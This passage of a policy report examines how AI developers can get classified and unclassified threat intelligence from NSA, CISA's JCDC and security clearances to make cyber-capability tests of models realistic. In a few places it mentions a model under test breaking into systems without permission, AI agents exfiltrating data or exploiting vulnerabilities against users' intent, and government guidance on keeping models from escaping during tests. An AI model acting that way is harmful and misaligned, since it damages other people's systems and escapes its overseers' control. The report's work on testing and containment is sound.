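An employee who already decides which tests get money and people can move some of both toward the search stage. This need not disclose anything, as long as open evidence also supports the choice and the employee doesn't hint at more. Such evidence often exists. For example, a published investigation of a break-in may describe intruders who searched a network for weeks. The employee can argue from that publicly, but is not allowed to add that classified records support the same conclusion. A cautious employee would first check with the sponsoring agency's security officer, who might object even to this. The method works only for direction, because a budget decision cannot convey a figure such as "three weeks" to the person setting a baseline.

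The employee can also ask the agency that wrote the report for a version that uncleared colleagues may read. Drafting the proposed wording in advance probably helps. For example, "Some state teams spend longer finding valuable data than breaking in" identifies neither the team nor the source, but it gives the test builders most of what they need. An agency might agree to release that sentence but not the figure of three weeks. If the employee believes the information should never have been classified, Executive Order 13526 allows a formal challenge and forbids retribution for making one. The agency decides in either case, and it has no duty to produce a releasable version before the model comes out.

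A third possibility is to build the task inside a cleared room, using the real figures. Because the task would be classified, the company would need either an accredited facility with enough computing power to run a frontier model or a classified network on which the model already runs. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggests that the second option is feasible, if the contract lets the company test for its own purposes. But only cleared people could review the model's steps, and they may be able to tell the rest of the company very little about why it passed or failed.

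The releasable sentence is the most useful of the three for a civilian test, because uncleared colleagues can use and challenge it. Unfortunately, the employee also has the least control over it.

### Passports, owners and loyalties

Only US citizens can get American security clearances. Homeland Security's form asks about citizenship, and contractors must see proof of it. A non-citizen with rare expertise can occasionally get a limited authorization, at Secret level at most. Because AI companies recruit worldwide, the person who best understands how a model behaves may be excluded from classified discussions. A company would then choose its cleared testers partly by citizenship, and the most skilled reviewer of their work might never see it. British rules cause a milder version of this problem. According to the government guide *Clearance and classification*, individuals can't apply for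 themselves, and applicants need an acceptable nationality profile, which leaves more room for judgement than a citizenship rule does.

Ownership is a problem for the company as a whole, because the government examines foreign ownership, control or influence before granting a facility clearance. On the standard form, the company must answer a question about any agreements with foreign persons. Contractors said at the March meeting that answering it takes months of internal coordination, mostly over commercial deals that have no bearing on security, and that they have only 30 days to report significant changes. An AI developer with overseas investors, offices and customers would have many agreements to list. Where foreign influence is substantial, the government may insist on vetted outside directors, or on proxy holders who vote the foreign owner's shares. PolicyRisk's *DoD Updates Form to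 Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* puts the number of people who complete the related questionnaires at about 256, so few companies go through this process.

Employees can also lose access through no fault of their own. Contractors can keep a clearance only while their work requires it, and an engineer who moves to a rival lab needs a new sponsor there. Homeland Security's form has a box for a change of company. Even a minor query can delay a move, because DCSA now continuously monitors about 984,000 people in industry. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complain that an unresolved alert can keep someone from joining a new program and that nobody can tell them when it will be resolved.

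The whole company may lose its relationship with the sponsor. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Anthropic refused the department's terms because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms that Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, described as the same compromise Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic said it would challenge any designation as a supply chain risk in court. Such a dispute is unrelated to cyber tests, but it can end the contracts that cleared staff depend on. A company that relied on those staff to keep its tests realistic would learn how much they had contributed only after they lost access.

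Divided loyalty is harder to measure. A cleared employee owes secrecy to the government and candor to the employer, and also has a career, and perhaps shares, that depend on the company's models reaching customers. If this employee says that a worrying result overstates the danger, for reasons that must remain secret, uncleared colleagues cannot tell whether the advice is sound or just convenient. An employee whose access depends on an agency's goodwill may also hesitate to tell that agency that its preferred test is poor. A second opinion from a cleared person outside the company, such as a government tester, would help with both problems. Nondisclosure agreements would help with neither, because they cover leaks rather than bias.

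### Small cells and temporary read-ins

Clearing a few people together is one way to address the problem of a cleared employee who cannot discuss classified evidence with colleagues. A useful group would include someone who knows threats, someone who builds the tests, and an executive with the authority to delay a release. They could debate the evidence among themselves, and the executive could act on it without explaining it to the whole company. The group need not be large. There is a precedent in the NCSC (2022) scheme for approved incident response firms, which help organizations recover from cyberattacks. The NCSC offered to sponsor up to two clearances per firm at Developed Vetting, the highest British level.

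Two cleared employees can receive a warning and steer an investigation, but testing a frontier model takes many more people, most of whom would still have only the information the cell could release. The cell's errors would also be hard to find. The case for cells is therefore good when the decision is narrow, such as whether to hold back a particular model, but weaker when the company needs a large set of tasks that it can keep revising.

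The need for secure rooms is becoming less of an obstacle for small groups. In the 2025 defense bill, Congress set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own facilities. At the March meeting, DCSA described a version that stores no data on the customer's site. Since January 2026, contractors have also been able to approve some of their own storage areas by following DCSA's procedures. A specialist testing firm might be able to work on a rented system, but these services are meant for ordinary classified work, and running a frontier model on one would be a much bigger job.

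Temporary read-ins are the other common proposal. Executive Order 12968, which governs eligibility for clearances, lets agencies grant temporary access in exceptional circumstances before an investigation is complete. An agency could use this power to bring in one expert for one decision, and some proposals for a cleared reserve would prepare such experts in advance. The expert could compare a classified attack sequence with the company's test and tell the agency which sentence the test builders most need. After returning to uncleared colleagues, the expert would have the same lifelong duty of secrecy as anyone else given access. A short read-in therefore works best when the agency agrees beforehand on something the expert may share with those colleagues.

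### Britain's Industry 100

Under Britain's Industry 100 scheme, companies lend staff part-time to NCSC, for anything from one day a week to one day a month. NCSC says that employers keep paying their salaries to maintain independence. The secondees work in NCSC's teams on jobs that it agrees with them. In October 2025 the scheme had 160 participants, its highest number so far, and NCSC listed AI among the areas in which it had added expertise.

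Every secondee needs a Security Check clearance. According to the British government's *SC guidance pack for applicants*, this level allows access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. It therefore allows slightly more access than the standard Homeland Security clearance. Secondees work where the agency already has approved rooms, so their employers don't have to build one.

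A witness described the scheme to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, as neutral territory where staff from rival firms work alongside officials without payment from the government. This could help AI developers, because engineers from two or three of them could go through the same classified material with the people who wrote it and agree on a description of an attack that all their employers may use. The person who wrote a report is best placed to say which details are sensitive. An engineer in the same room can ask that person for different wording on the spot, whereas an American employee with a Homeland Security clearance has to send the request through a sponsor.

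NCSC has published no example of a secondee using the scheme to improve a model test. Its highlights for 2025 include research on risks to aviation and work on sharing threat indicators. It also reports that hosts rated over 80 percent of secondees as valuable or better, but that rating measures the benefit to NCSC, not to the secondees' employers. NCSC chooses the placements, and a secondee who comes in one day a month will see only a small part of its work. Secondees still can't tell their company a classified reason for changing a test unless NCSC has cleared some of it for release.

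## NSA's direct partnerships with AI companies

NSA avoids part of the clearance problem by working with companies mostly at the unclassified level, through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It set up the center in 2020 outside the fence of its Maryland headquarters. Unlike other NSA sites, the building has Wi-Fi, open work areas and many windows, according to CBS News. It also has some classified rooms for partners with clearances, CBS reported.

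Any company, including an AI developer, can get free services from the center if it has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. According to NSA, these services include threat intelligence, a filter that blocks connections to malicious internet domains, and automated break-in tests of the company's internal network.

NSA is more selective about two-way exchange. NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* describes relationships, under nondisclosure agreements, with major IT and security companies that can protect many customers at once. Analysts at NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center talk with partners on ordinary office software such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to INSA's *Harnessing the Power of Industry Partnership* (2022), an account of a talk by the center's chief at the time. CyberScoop's *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’* reports that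 the center ran more than 200 of these channels.

NSA contributes what it learns about foreign hackers, partly from signals intelligence, and companies contribute what they see on networks NSA doesn't monitor. An NSA official gave an example in The Washington Times (2024). NSA knew that attackers were targeting a particular capability offered by one of the center's partners. It bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and worked with four companies to limit the danger. The companies could help without learning how NSA knew about the targeting.

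Companies take some legal risk, because CISA 2015's immunity generally does not cover indicators sent directly to an NSA channel, and a nondisclosure agreement with NSA would not stop a customer from suing.

The center's published figures give little indication of how much intelligence it and its partners exchange. CyberScoop reported more than 250 partners, and NSA (2024) later reported more than 1,000. The larger number includes everyone who signed up for services, including small contractors. NSA also states that the center and its partners have "hardened billions of endpoints", meaning devices such as laptops and phones. A few updates from large software companies could account for most of that, and the number doesn't measure how many attacks failed as a result.

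The center later added AI developers to its partners. In 2024 its chief, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times that it was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies", which she did not name. NSA would tell them what it knew about states that target AI companies or try to misuse AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. Knowing which hackers misuse a model, and for what, would help a developer improve its threat model.

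Joshua Rudd, now NSA's director, gave a narrower account in January 2026, in written answers published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. He wrote that NSA had made significant progress in giving AI companies information they could use to protect their networks. He promised to keep sharing helpful unclassified information while protecting what was classified. Neither official mentioned how long attackers' work takes, or any other information that could be used for a human baseline.

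### The AI Security Center

AI companies deal with the Collaboration Center's AI Security Center, which NSA announced in 2023 and has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the AI Security Center's original tasks included "evaluation methodology" and risk frameworks, meant to help the national security agencies and defense contractors adopt AI safely.

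Congress later wrote the center into law. According to the senators' questions to Rudd, its duties are to give guidance on threats to AI systems and on protecting AI technology from theft by foreign states, and to promote the secure use of AI on national security systems. NSA's director may add other functions. These could include helping companies test how well their models can hack, but the named duties all concern protecting AI from attackers.

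NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." The page goes on to describe attacks on training data and models, including theft and damage. The center mostly studies these threats to models, although its definition surely also covers a model that breaks into a hospital's network for a user. AI cyber assessments measure that second kind of risk, a model's ability to attack other systems. Much of the same expertise applies to both, since an analyst who knows how a foreign team gets into an AI company's servers also knows which steps a realistic test should contain.

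### What section 4(c) offers

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), better known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, mainly directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", with NSA working through its AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies. The only threat the section mentions is malicious distillation, which means copying a model through its answers.

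The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors

The memorandum required officials to develop partnerships, but every item on this list is optional, so a partnership that only improved a data center's physical security would comply. The memorandum also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

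Several of the items are vague. The section does not specify whether the threat intelligence would be classified, though the comparison with defense contractors suggests it would be unclassified, like the Collaboration Center's usual services. Help with vetting could mean speeding up clearances or checking job applicants for links to foreign spies. In a red-team exercise, NSA's hackers might attack the company's network or try to make its model misbehave. They might also have the model attack a test network, which would come close to an AI cyber assessment.

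### Using the knowledge to test a model

Suppose NSA warns an AI developer that a foreign team steals models by first breaking into a small supplier that maintains the developer's servers. The developer's security staff check their suppliers. The staff who test its next model would like to add the same route of attack to a test network, to see whether the model can find it.

Section 4(c) does not forbid a developer from using an NSA warning to build tests. Any limits would come from the nondisclosure agreement, the conditions NSA attaches to the warning, and classification. If the warning is unclassified, the developer can probably use it this way. Walter said in a 2024 interview that partner companies can do what they want with the information. The remark cannot override a signed agreement, but it suggests that NSA does not usually police how companies use its information. If the warning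 is classified, a security engineer's need to know does not extend to the people who build tests, so NSA, or whichever agency produced the information, would have to agree to that use.

One can reasonably argue that NSA should refuse. The memorandum covers testing in other sections. Section 4(b) calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, and section 5(f) orders NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". Executive Order 14409 separately gives NSA a role in judging models' hacking ability. An NSA lawyer could conclude that the president wanted 4(c) partnerships to protect AI and had made other arrangements for testing it.

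On the other hand, a model that can hack may endanger its own developer's network, so measuring this ability is part of securing the technology. The agencies already seem to accept this reasoning. In October, NSA joined CAISI, CISA and others in publishing guidance on incidents in which a model under test breaks into systems without permission. The argument supports tests of what a model might do inside the company, but it is weaker for tests of how much the model would help a foreign team attack other targets.

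NSA's choice of what to share may well limit testers more than any rule about how they may use it. Analysts who want to protect an AI company will look for intelligence about people who attack AI companies. They have no reason to look up how long a foreign team needs to take over a power company's network, the kind of figure a human baseline requires. A partnership agreement could name the company's test builders as recipients and permit them to use the information in assessments, but NSA would still need a reason to search its files on their behalf.

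### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October. By early December NSA had apparently not announced any partnership under section 4(c). This is only weak evidence that none exists, because NSA rarely names its partners. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of "a lot of conversations" with frontier AI companies but did not identify them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

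The visible results of these partnerships are public documents. NSA (2026) describes the October 20 guidance as ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents in which an AI agent takes serious actions its user did not intend. Examples include moving sensitive data out of a system and exploiting a vulnerability to get into one. The guidance could help a company run a dangerous test safely, but it is not meant to make the test more like a real intrusion.

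On 8 September, shortly before the deadline, NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to the agencies, MeriTalk reports, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In April, the White House was already planning to share information on such campaigns with AI companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

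The advisory presents knowledge about intentions and targets in a form that anyone may use. But AI companies can see suspicious queries in their own logs, so the agencies probably added most by identifying who was behind them. Because the advisory is about copying models, it gives little help to someone building a test of network intrusion.

Kosiba said at the same event in August that NSA wants "access to all the models." Defense One notes that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside government, or using it to test the security of classified networks. An AI company negotiating a partnership can therefore offer access in exchange for what it wants from NSA.

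### Contracts and waivers

Vinh Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government cannot build frontier models itself, so it tries to shape its relationship with the companies that can. By Nguyen's account, the government offers these companies large contracts and partnerships that include threat intelligence, and it can end the contracts of those that break its terms.

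Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires officials, within the limits of the law, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. The requirement also covers subcontracts. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

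Agencies may grant waivers for relationships needed for national security, including "threat intelligence sharing" and test arrangements. A waiver lasts at most a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

A partnership under section 4(c) does not have to involve a contract for services, so a company could in principle lose its contracts and remain a partner. But the White House listed threat intelligence sharing among the possible exceptions, which implies that ending a contract could otherwise stop the sharing. A company that lost its last defense contract might also no longer qualify for the Collaboration Center's free services. Even with a waiver, the company would depend on an agency head being willing to defend the relationship to the White House every year.

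Sharing threat intelligence gives the government some leverage over a company's terms of use, and perhaps over what the company says about the agencies' own tests. There is no public evidence that NSA has used threat intelligence as leverage. The leverage is limited while most of the information is unclassified and meant for network defense, because losing it would hurt a company's security team more than its testers. It would grow if companies came to rely on NSA for the baselines in their assessments. NSA also depends on the companies, because they see how foreign hackers use their models.

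### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before the memorandum and is the best available example of how such a break works. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, and the company refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

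The department argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might limit what its systems do. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument, two to one, on 25 September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

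Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for refusing a customer's terms. A federal judge in California largely agreed in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation". The California ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The courts in California and Washington considered different legal powers, so the Washington ruling did not overturn the California one, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

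On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

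NSA did not cut its ties with Anthropic, even though it is part of the Defense Department. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reports that NSA obtained exceptions and was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model in August. It was testing the defenses of American military networks and checking how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of a separate dispute over export controls.

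These exceptions kept Anthropic's model available to NSA. There is no public information on whether NSA kept sharing threat intelligence with Anthropic. The September advisory on attempts to copy Claude was public, so the company would have had access to it regardless. Private warnings depend on whether NSA wants to continue the relationship, and it had a strong reason to because it wanted to use Mythos. An AI developer with a weaker model would have less to offer NSA in a similar dispute.

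## CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

An AI developer that wants threat knowledge without depending on the Defense Department can try CISA, a civilian agency. CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that officials and companies could respond to attacks and plan for later ones together. NSA takes part. According to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*, so do Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop large AI models.

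Membership is voluntary, and CISA's *JCDC FAQs* state that it does not affect whether a company wins federal contracts. On paper, at least, this makes JCDC membership safer than an NSA partnership for a company that gets into a dispute like Anthropic's.

JCDC's legal basis is the annual defense bill for 2021, which provided for a joint office to plan cyber defense with companies. Congress designated the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, NSA, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as members. By May 2024 JCDC had 321 partner organizations from 12 sectors of critical infrastructure, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). JCDC also exchanges information with more than 100 cyber defense organizations abroad.

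CISA expects members to contribute information as well as receive it, and to send people with operational jobs, such as threat analysts and incident responders. An AI developer's representative is therefore likely to work on defending the company's own systems. Colleagues who build model tests will learn about a threat only if that person is allowed to tell them.

### From a tip to an advisory

JCDC's daily exchanges mostly take place on Slack. Some channels serve a whole sector, some last only as long as an incident, and smaller ones are used for sensitive operations. For one-way messages to larger groups, CISA uses email and the Homeland Security Information Network, a government portal.

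In 2023, attackers were using a flaw in Citrix networking products to plant webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. According to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*, the agency opened a real-time exchange with the companies that had the best view of the attacks. The companies sent threat indicators, ways to detect the attackers, and descriptions of their methods. CISA combined these and passed them to federal, state and local governments and to foreign partners. This prompted more companies to send technical details, which CISA used to update its public advisory.

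This is a good example of JCDC passing on knowledge that a test builder could use. A description of what intruders do after they get into a device can become a step in a cyber range, long after the device's owner has fixed the flaw. But the methods came from private companies that had watched the attacks, so we can't learn much from this case about what NSA contributes.

Planning is slower, with CISA picking its priorities once a year. In 2024 they were defending against advanced (usually state-backed) hacking groups, raising basic security standards, and anticipating risks from new technology. Most planning efforts involve no more than 20 organizations, chosen for their expertise. CISA, other agencies or the companies carry out each plan, and the wider security community usually gets guidance or some other product.

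A JCDC planning effort could in principle bring together NSA, CAISI and two AI developers to agree on an unclassified description of how a skilled team attacks a power company. JCDC already adds other agencies to an effort when it needs their expertise. The obstacle might be that CISA wants JCDC to work on defending networks, and testing a model's hacking ability helps with that only indirectly.

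### The AI playbook

JCDC's main product for AI companies is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA released on 14 January 2025. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) described it as a plan for reporting and sharing details about threats to AI models.

Two tabletop exercises preceded it, in which participants talked through an imaginary incident. In June 2024, more than 50 people from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through an attack involving an AI-enabled system. Lisa Einstein, who helped run this exercise, became CISA's first chief AI officer that August, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). The second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, covered an AI security incident in the financial sector. Both exercises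 rehearsed how organizations would respond to an incident together, which is a different problem from measuring what a model can do to a network.

The playbook includes a checklist for companies reporting an incident or a flaw. CISA would like to know, among other things:

- how the company discovered the problem, and how confident it is
- which model and software the problem affects, and who the victims are
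- how the attacker got in, and whether they moved to other machines
- which tools and techniques the attacker used, ideally with references to MITRE ATT&CK
- which defenses the attacker evaded, and how they covered their tracks
- the prompt used against a model, along with the model's response
- when each malicious address or file was active

A company with an unpublished method of exploiting a flaw should send it through CISA's separate vulnerability reporting form, because the method is too sensitive for the ordinary channels. CISA also welcomes incomplete reports.

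A well-completed checklist would be useful to a test builder because it would describe a real attack step by step and might note which defenses hindered the attackers. The times could also help estimate roughly how fast the attackers worked. However, CISA wants the times for a different purpose, and an address may stay active long after the attackers have finished with it. Unfortunately for test builders, this information mostly flows from companies to CISA.

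CISA checks each report it receives, combines it with other information, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then warn victims, tell other organizations how to detect the attack, work with partners against the attacker's servers, or publish an advisory. It may also ask the company for a longer technical exchange. Since everything under the playbook is voluntary, even a careful report does not entitle a company to any of this. Removing identifying details protects the company but can also remove what a tester most wants to know, such as the type of network the intruders were in.

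The playbook excludes AI safety, which CISA describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. Under the playbook, companies should handle those risks through their own procedures. It is unclear whether the playbook covers a model that breaks into a simulated hospital network during a test. The ability is a cybersecurity matter, but the harms people worry about are mostly ones the playbook excludes, and nobody has attacked a real system. If somebody then used the model against a real hospital, the playbook would clearly cover the incident.

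An ordinary test score would probably get little attention under the playbook, just as it probably falls outside the 2015 Act.

### Who may see what

JCDC's members mark the information they share with labels such as those of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a common scheme for unclassified security information. The supplier chooses the label, and recipients need the supplier's permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. JCDC's playbook does not assign a particular label to AI reports, so any of the five TLP labels could apply.

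| Label | Who may receive the information | Use in a developer's model test |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals in the exchange | None, unless a test builder took part |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Possible inside the company |
| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | Possible inside the company, but an outside evaluator is not normally a client |
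| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Possible, and the company could discuss it with other testers |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Unrestricted, including in a published test |

These labels are much more flexible than classification. A developer's threat analyst can pass an AMBER report to a test builder at the same company without a clearance, a secure room or contact with an agency, provided the test builder needs it for their work. The supplier may object that it shared the report to stop an attack rather than to improve a test. The company could settle this by asking first, and the supplier can answer directly if the report is unclassified.

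A developer that builds a task from a report marked AMBER may not be able to show the task to CAISI or a private testing group, let alone publish it. Civilian evaluators and other outsiders would then have to take the developer's word that the task is realistic.

### What reaches AI developers

None of the platforms that CISA lists for JCDC is meant for classified material. A secret NSA report can therefore enter JCDC's ordinary channels only after NSA releases a version at a lower classification level. A Slack channel shared by analysts from several hundred companies is unsuitable for compartmented reports, though members with clearances may get classified briefings in other ways.

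There seems to be no public count of how much information agencies send to AI developers through JCDC, or how much of it was originally classified. The advisory committee heard praise for a "near-real-time" two-way exchange of intelligence during Russia's war in Ukraine, which suggests that agencies can release useful material quickly in a crisis they all care about. It is less clear whether they would release it quickly enough to fit an AI company's test schedule.

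Other companies may be the more valuable source. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), given to Congress in June 2026, includes several examples from Google's threat intelligence group, which Joyce leads. Google had caught criminals using an AI model to help find an undisclosed software flaw and build an attack on it. It had also seen a North Korean group send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze exploits, and a group with suspected links to China use AI agents against Asian technology companies.

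These fully qualify as attackers' methods, and they show which steps attackers already use models for. Google's investigators pass such lessons directly to the engineers at Google DeepMind, so Google hardly needs JCDC for them. A developer without a large threat intelligence business could learn more than Google from other members' reports.

Some of this information is also available without the government. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the same hearing that the Forum runs a private channel through which its six member companies exchange threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and information about what frontier models can do. The information about model capabilities is much closer to an AI cyber assessment than anything on CISA's checklist. JCDC should have an advantage over the Forum because intelligence agencies take part, but this helps a tester only if those agencies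 contribute something companies have not already seen.

### Complaints before the cuts

Some members had lost patience with JCDC by early 2024. Five outside security professionals told Politico that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing or cut back sharply (*Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an analyst at the security firm SentinelOne, called JCDC "dead for a while now."

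The trouble was partly political. Conservatives accused CISA of censorship over its work on election disinformation. JCDC played no part in moderating online content, but its outside contributors feared they would become targets too. Founders of a volunteer group that had worked with CISA received death threats. An executive at another firm scaled back a plan to share ransomware data because CISA had not publicly supported the group.

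The complaints about how JCDC worked are more relevant to AI tests. A former CISA official estimated that only a dozen of JCDC's roughly 200 staff were technical specialists. Members described a unit full of lawyers and policy people who could manage relationships with large companies but could not judge a tip. One senior analyst recalled that CISA took months to pass on a warning about an imminent ransomware attack, and by then the attackers had struck. Politico could not confirm this account.

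Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, replied that the agency had not noticed any significant drop in participation. He added that technical experts from elsewhere in CISA regularly helped, and that long-term planning with NSA, the FBI and industry remained strong. Both sides could be right about participation, since a company can remain a member after its best analysts stop posting.

Two reviews followed. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that bureaucratic problems hampered sharing and could confuse participants (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*). CISA's own advisory committee was more favorable. It praised JCDC's work on Ukraine and on Log4j, a flaw in very widely used software, but recommended less policy discussion, clear membership rules and a "smart Rolodex" of who is good at what.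 The committee advises CISA's director and wrote the review at the agency's request, so it is not fully independent, though its members came largely from industry.

Jen Easterly, CISA's director until January 2025, accepted all three recommendations. Her *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024) states that by October 2024 JCDC had opened new channels for urgent incidents and started a monthly report to partners on its work. JCDC was also considering smaller groups for members with a common interest, including one for AI. The committee had asked for membership criteria within 60 days, but four months later the completion date was still "TBD".

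A specialist AI group with a few good analysts might have addressed several of the complaints, but CISA began losing the people who would have run it.

### JCDC and CISA in 2025 and 2026

JCDC depended on contractors for much of its daily work, including writing memos and maintaining relations with other agencies. Its main contract, with the firm ICF, expired on 25 July 2025 when the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew it in time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10. If the 200 people in the earlier estimate included contractors, JCDC lost about half its workforce within days.

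CISA could keep the last 10 with emergency money until the end of September, and it had asked for a one-year extension of the contract. It is not publicly clear whether the department approved the extension. A CISA spokesperson said the agency was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but declined to say what they were.

CISA as a whole was also shrinking. When Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported on the first cuts, Bridget Bean, then the acting director, replied that CISA had "the right team in place." Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security laid off about 176 more people in October 2025, apparently most or all of them at CISA. PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security* describes an April 2026 House hearing where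 witnesses and lawmakers warned that the losses had damaged CISA's ability to work with companies.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agency's condition last May. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The White House's budget proposal would cut up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs, although the agency also planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. Einstein, the chief AI officer, had left in 2025, and nobody had replaced her. CISA was not among the government agencies that first received access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to send threat intelligence to at CISA.

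Some of the experts Axios consulted doubted that CISA had been very effective even before the cuts, and Politico's reporting on JCDC partly supports them. The same industry source also considered many of the remaining employees experienced, including Nick Andersen, the acting director. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that Andersen, still acting director in September, wanted to hire infrastructure experts with broad knowledge. Generalists are a sensible choice for a small agency with many sectors to cover, but they are less likely to spot flaws in a test of an AI model.

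Executive Order 14409 requires CISA to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get access to AI tools for defense. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models past NSA's classified threshold. After President Trump signed the order in June 2026, Andersen told a conference that CISA would also work with developers on securing their models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In October, CISA and NSA led the writing of voluntary guidance on keeping models from escaping during tests. Johnson (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. But CISA has been absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force, Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

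The order also makes CISA, NSA and the Treasury jointly responsible for setting up the classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some of CISA's cleared staff may therefore learn what NSA considers important in a hacking test. They could not repeat it to JCDC's members, but they would know which unclassified version to request.

### The civilian route to NSA's knowledge

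CISA has presented JCDC as a way to solve the old problem of getting intelligence to companies. JCDC is outside the intelligence community and has no power to regulate the companies it works with, so they have less reason to fear that their reports will be used against them. It can also send a warning to hundreds of organizations, whereas NSA works closely with a few. These are good reasons for a company to choose JCDC when reporting misuse of its model, as long as the 2015 Act remains in force.

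They are much less useful to a company that wants to learn something. CISA doesn't own NSA's information, so it can pass on only what NSA chooses to release. NSA can also reach AI developers without CISA, through its own Collaboration Center, when it has something detailed to share with a few companies. It has most reason to use JCDC for information that is safe to share with a large group, which is usually too general to set a human baseline or choose the steps of a difficult cyber range.

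CISA could still help before models are released. Suppose NSA has a secret report on how a foreign team searches a network, and three developers are testing whether their models can do the same. A cleared CISA analyst who understood both the report and the tests could tell NSA which two sentences the testers need and leave out everything that points to the source. NSA's analysts may not know how the tests work, and the developers don't know the report exists. The CISA analyst would need a technical background, regular contact with the people who build the tests, and enough standing at NSA to get an answer before the models come out.

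## Information sharing and analysis centers and the planned AI center

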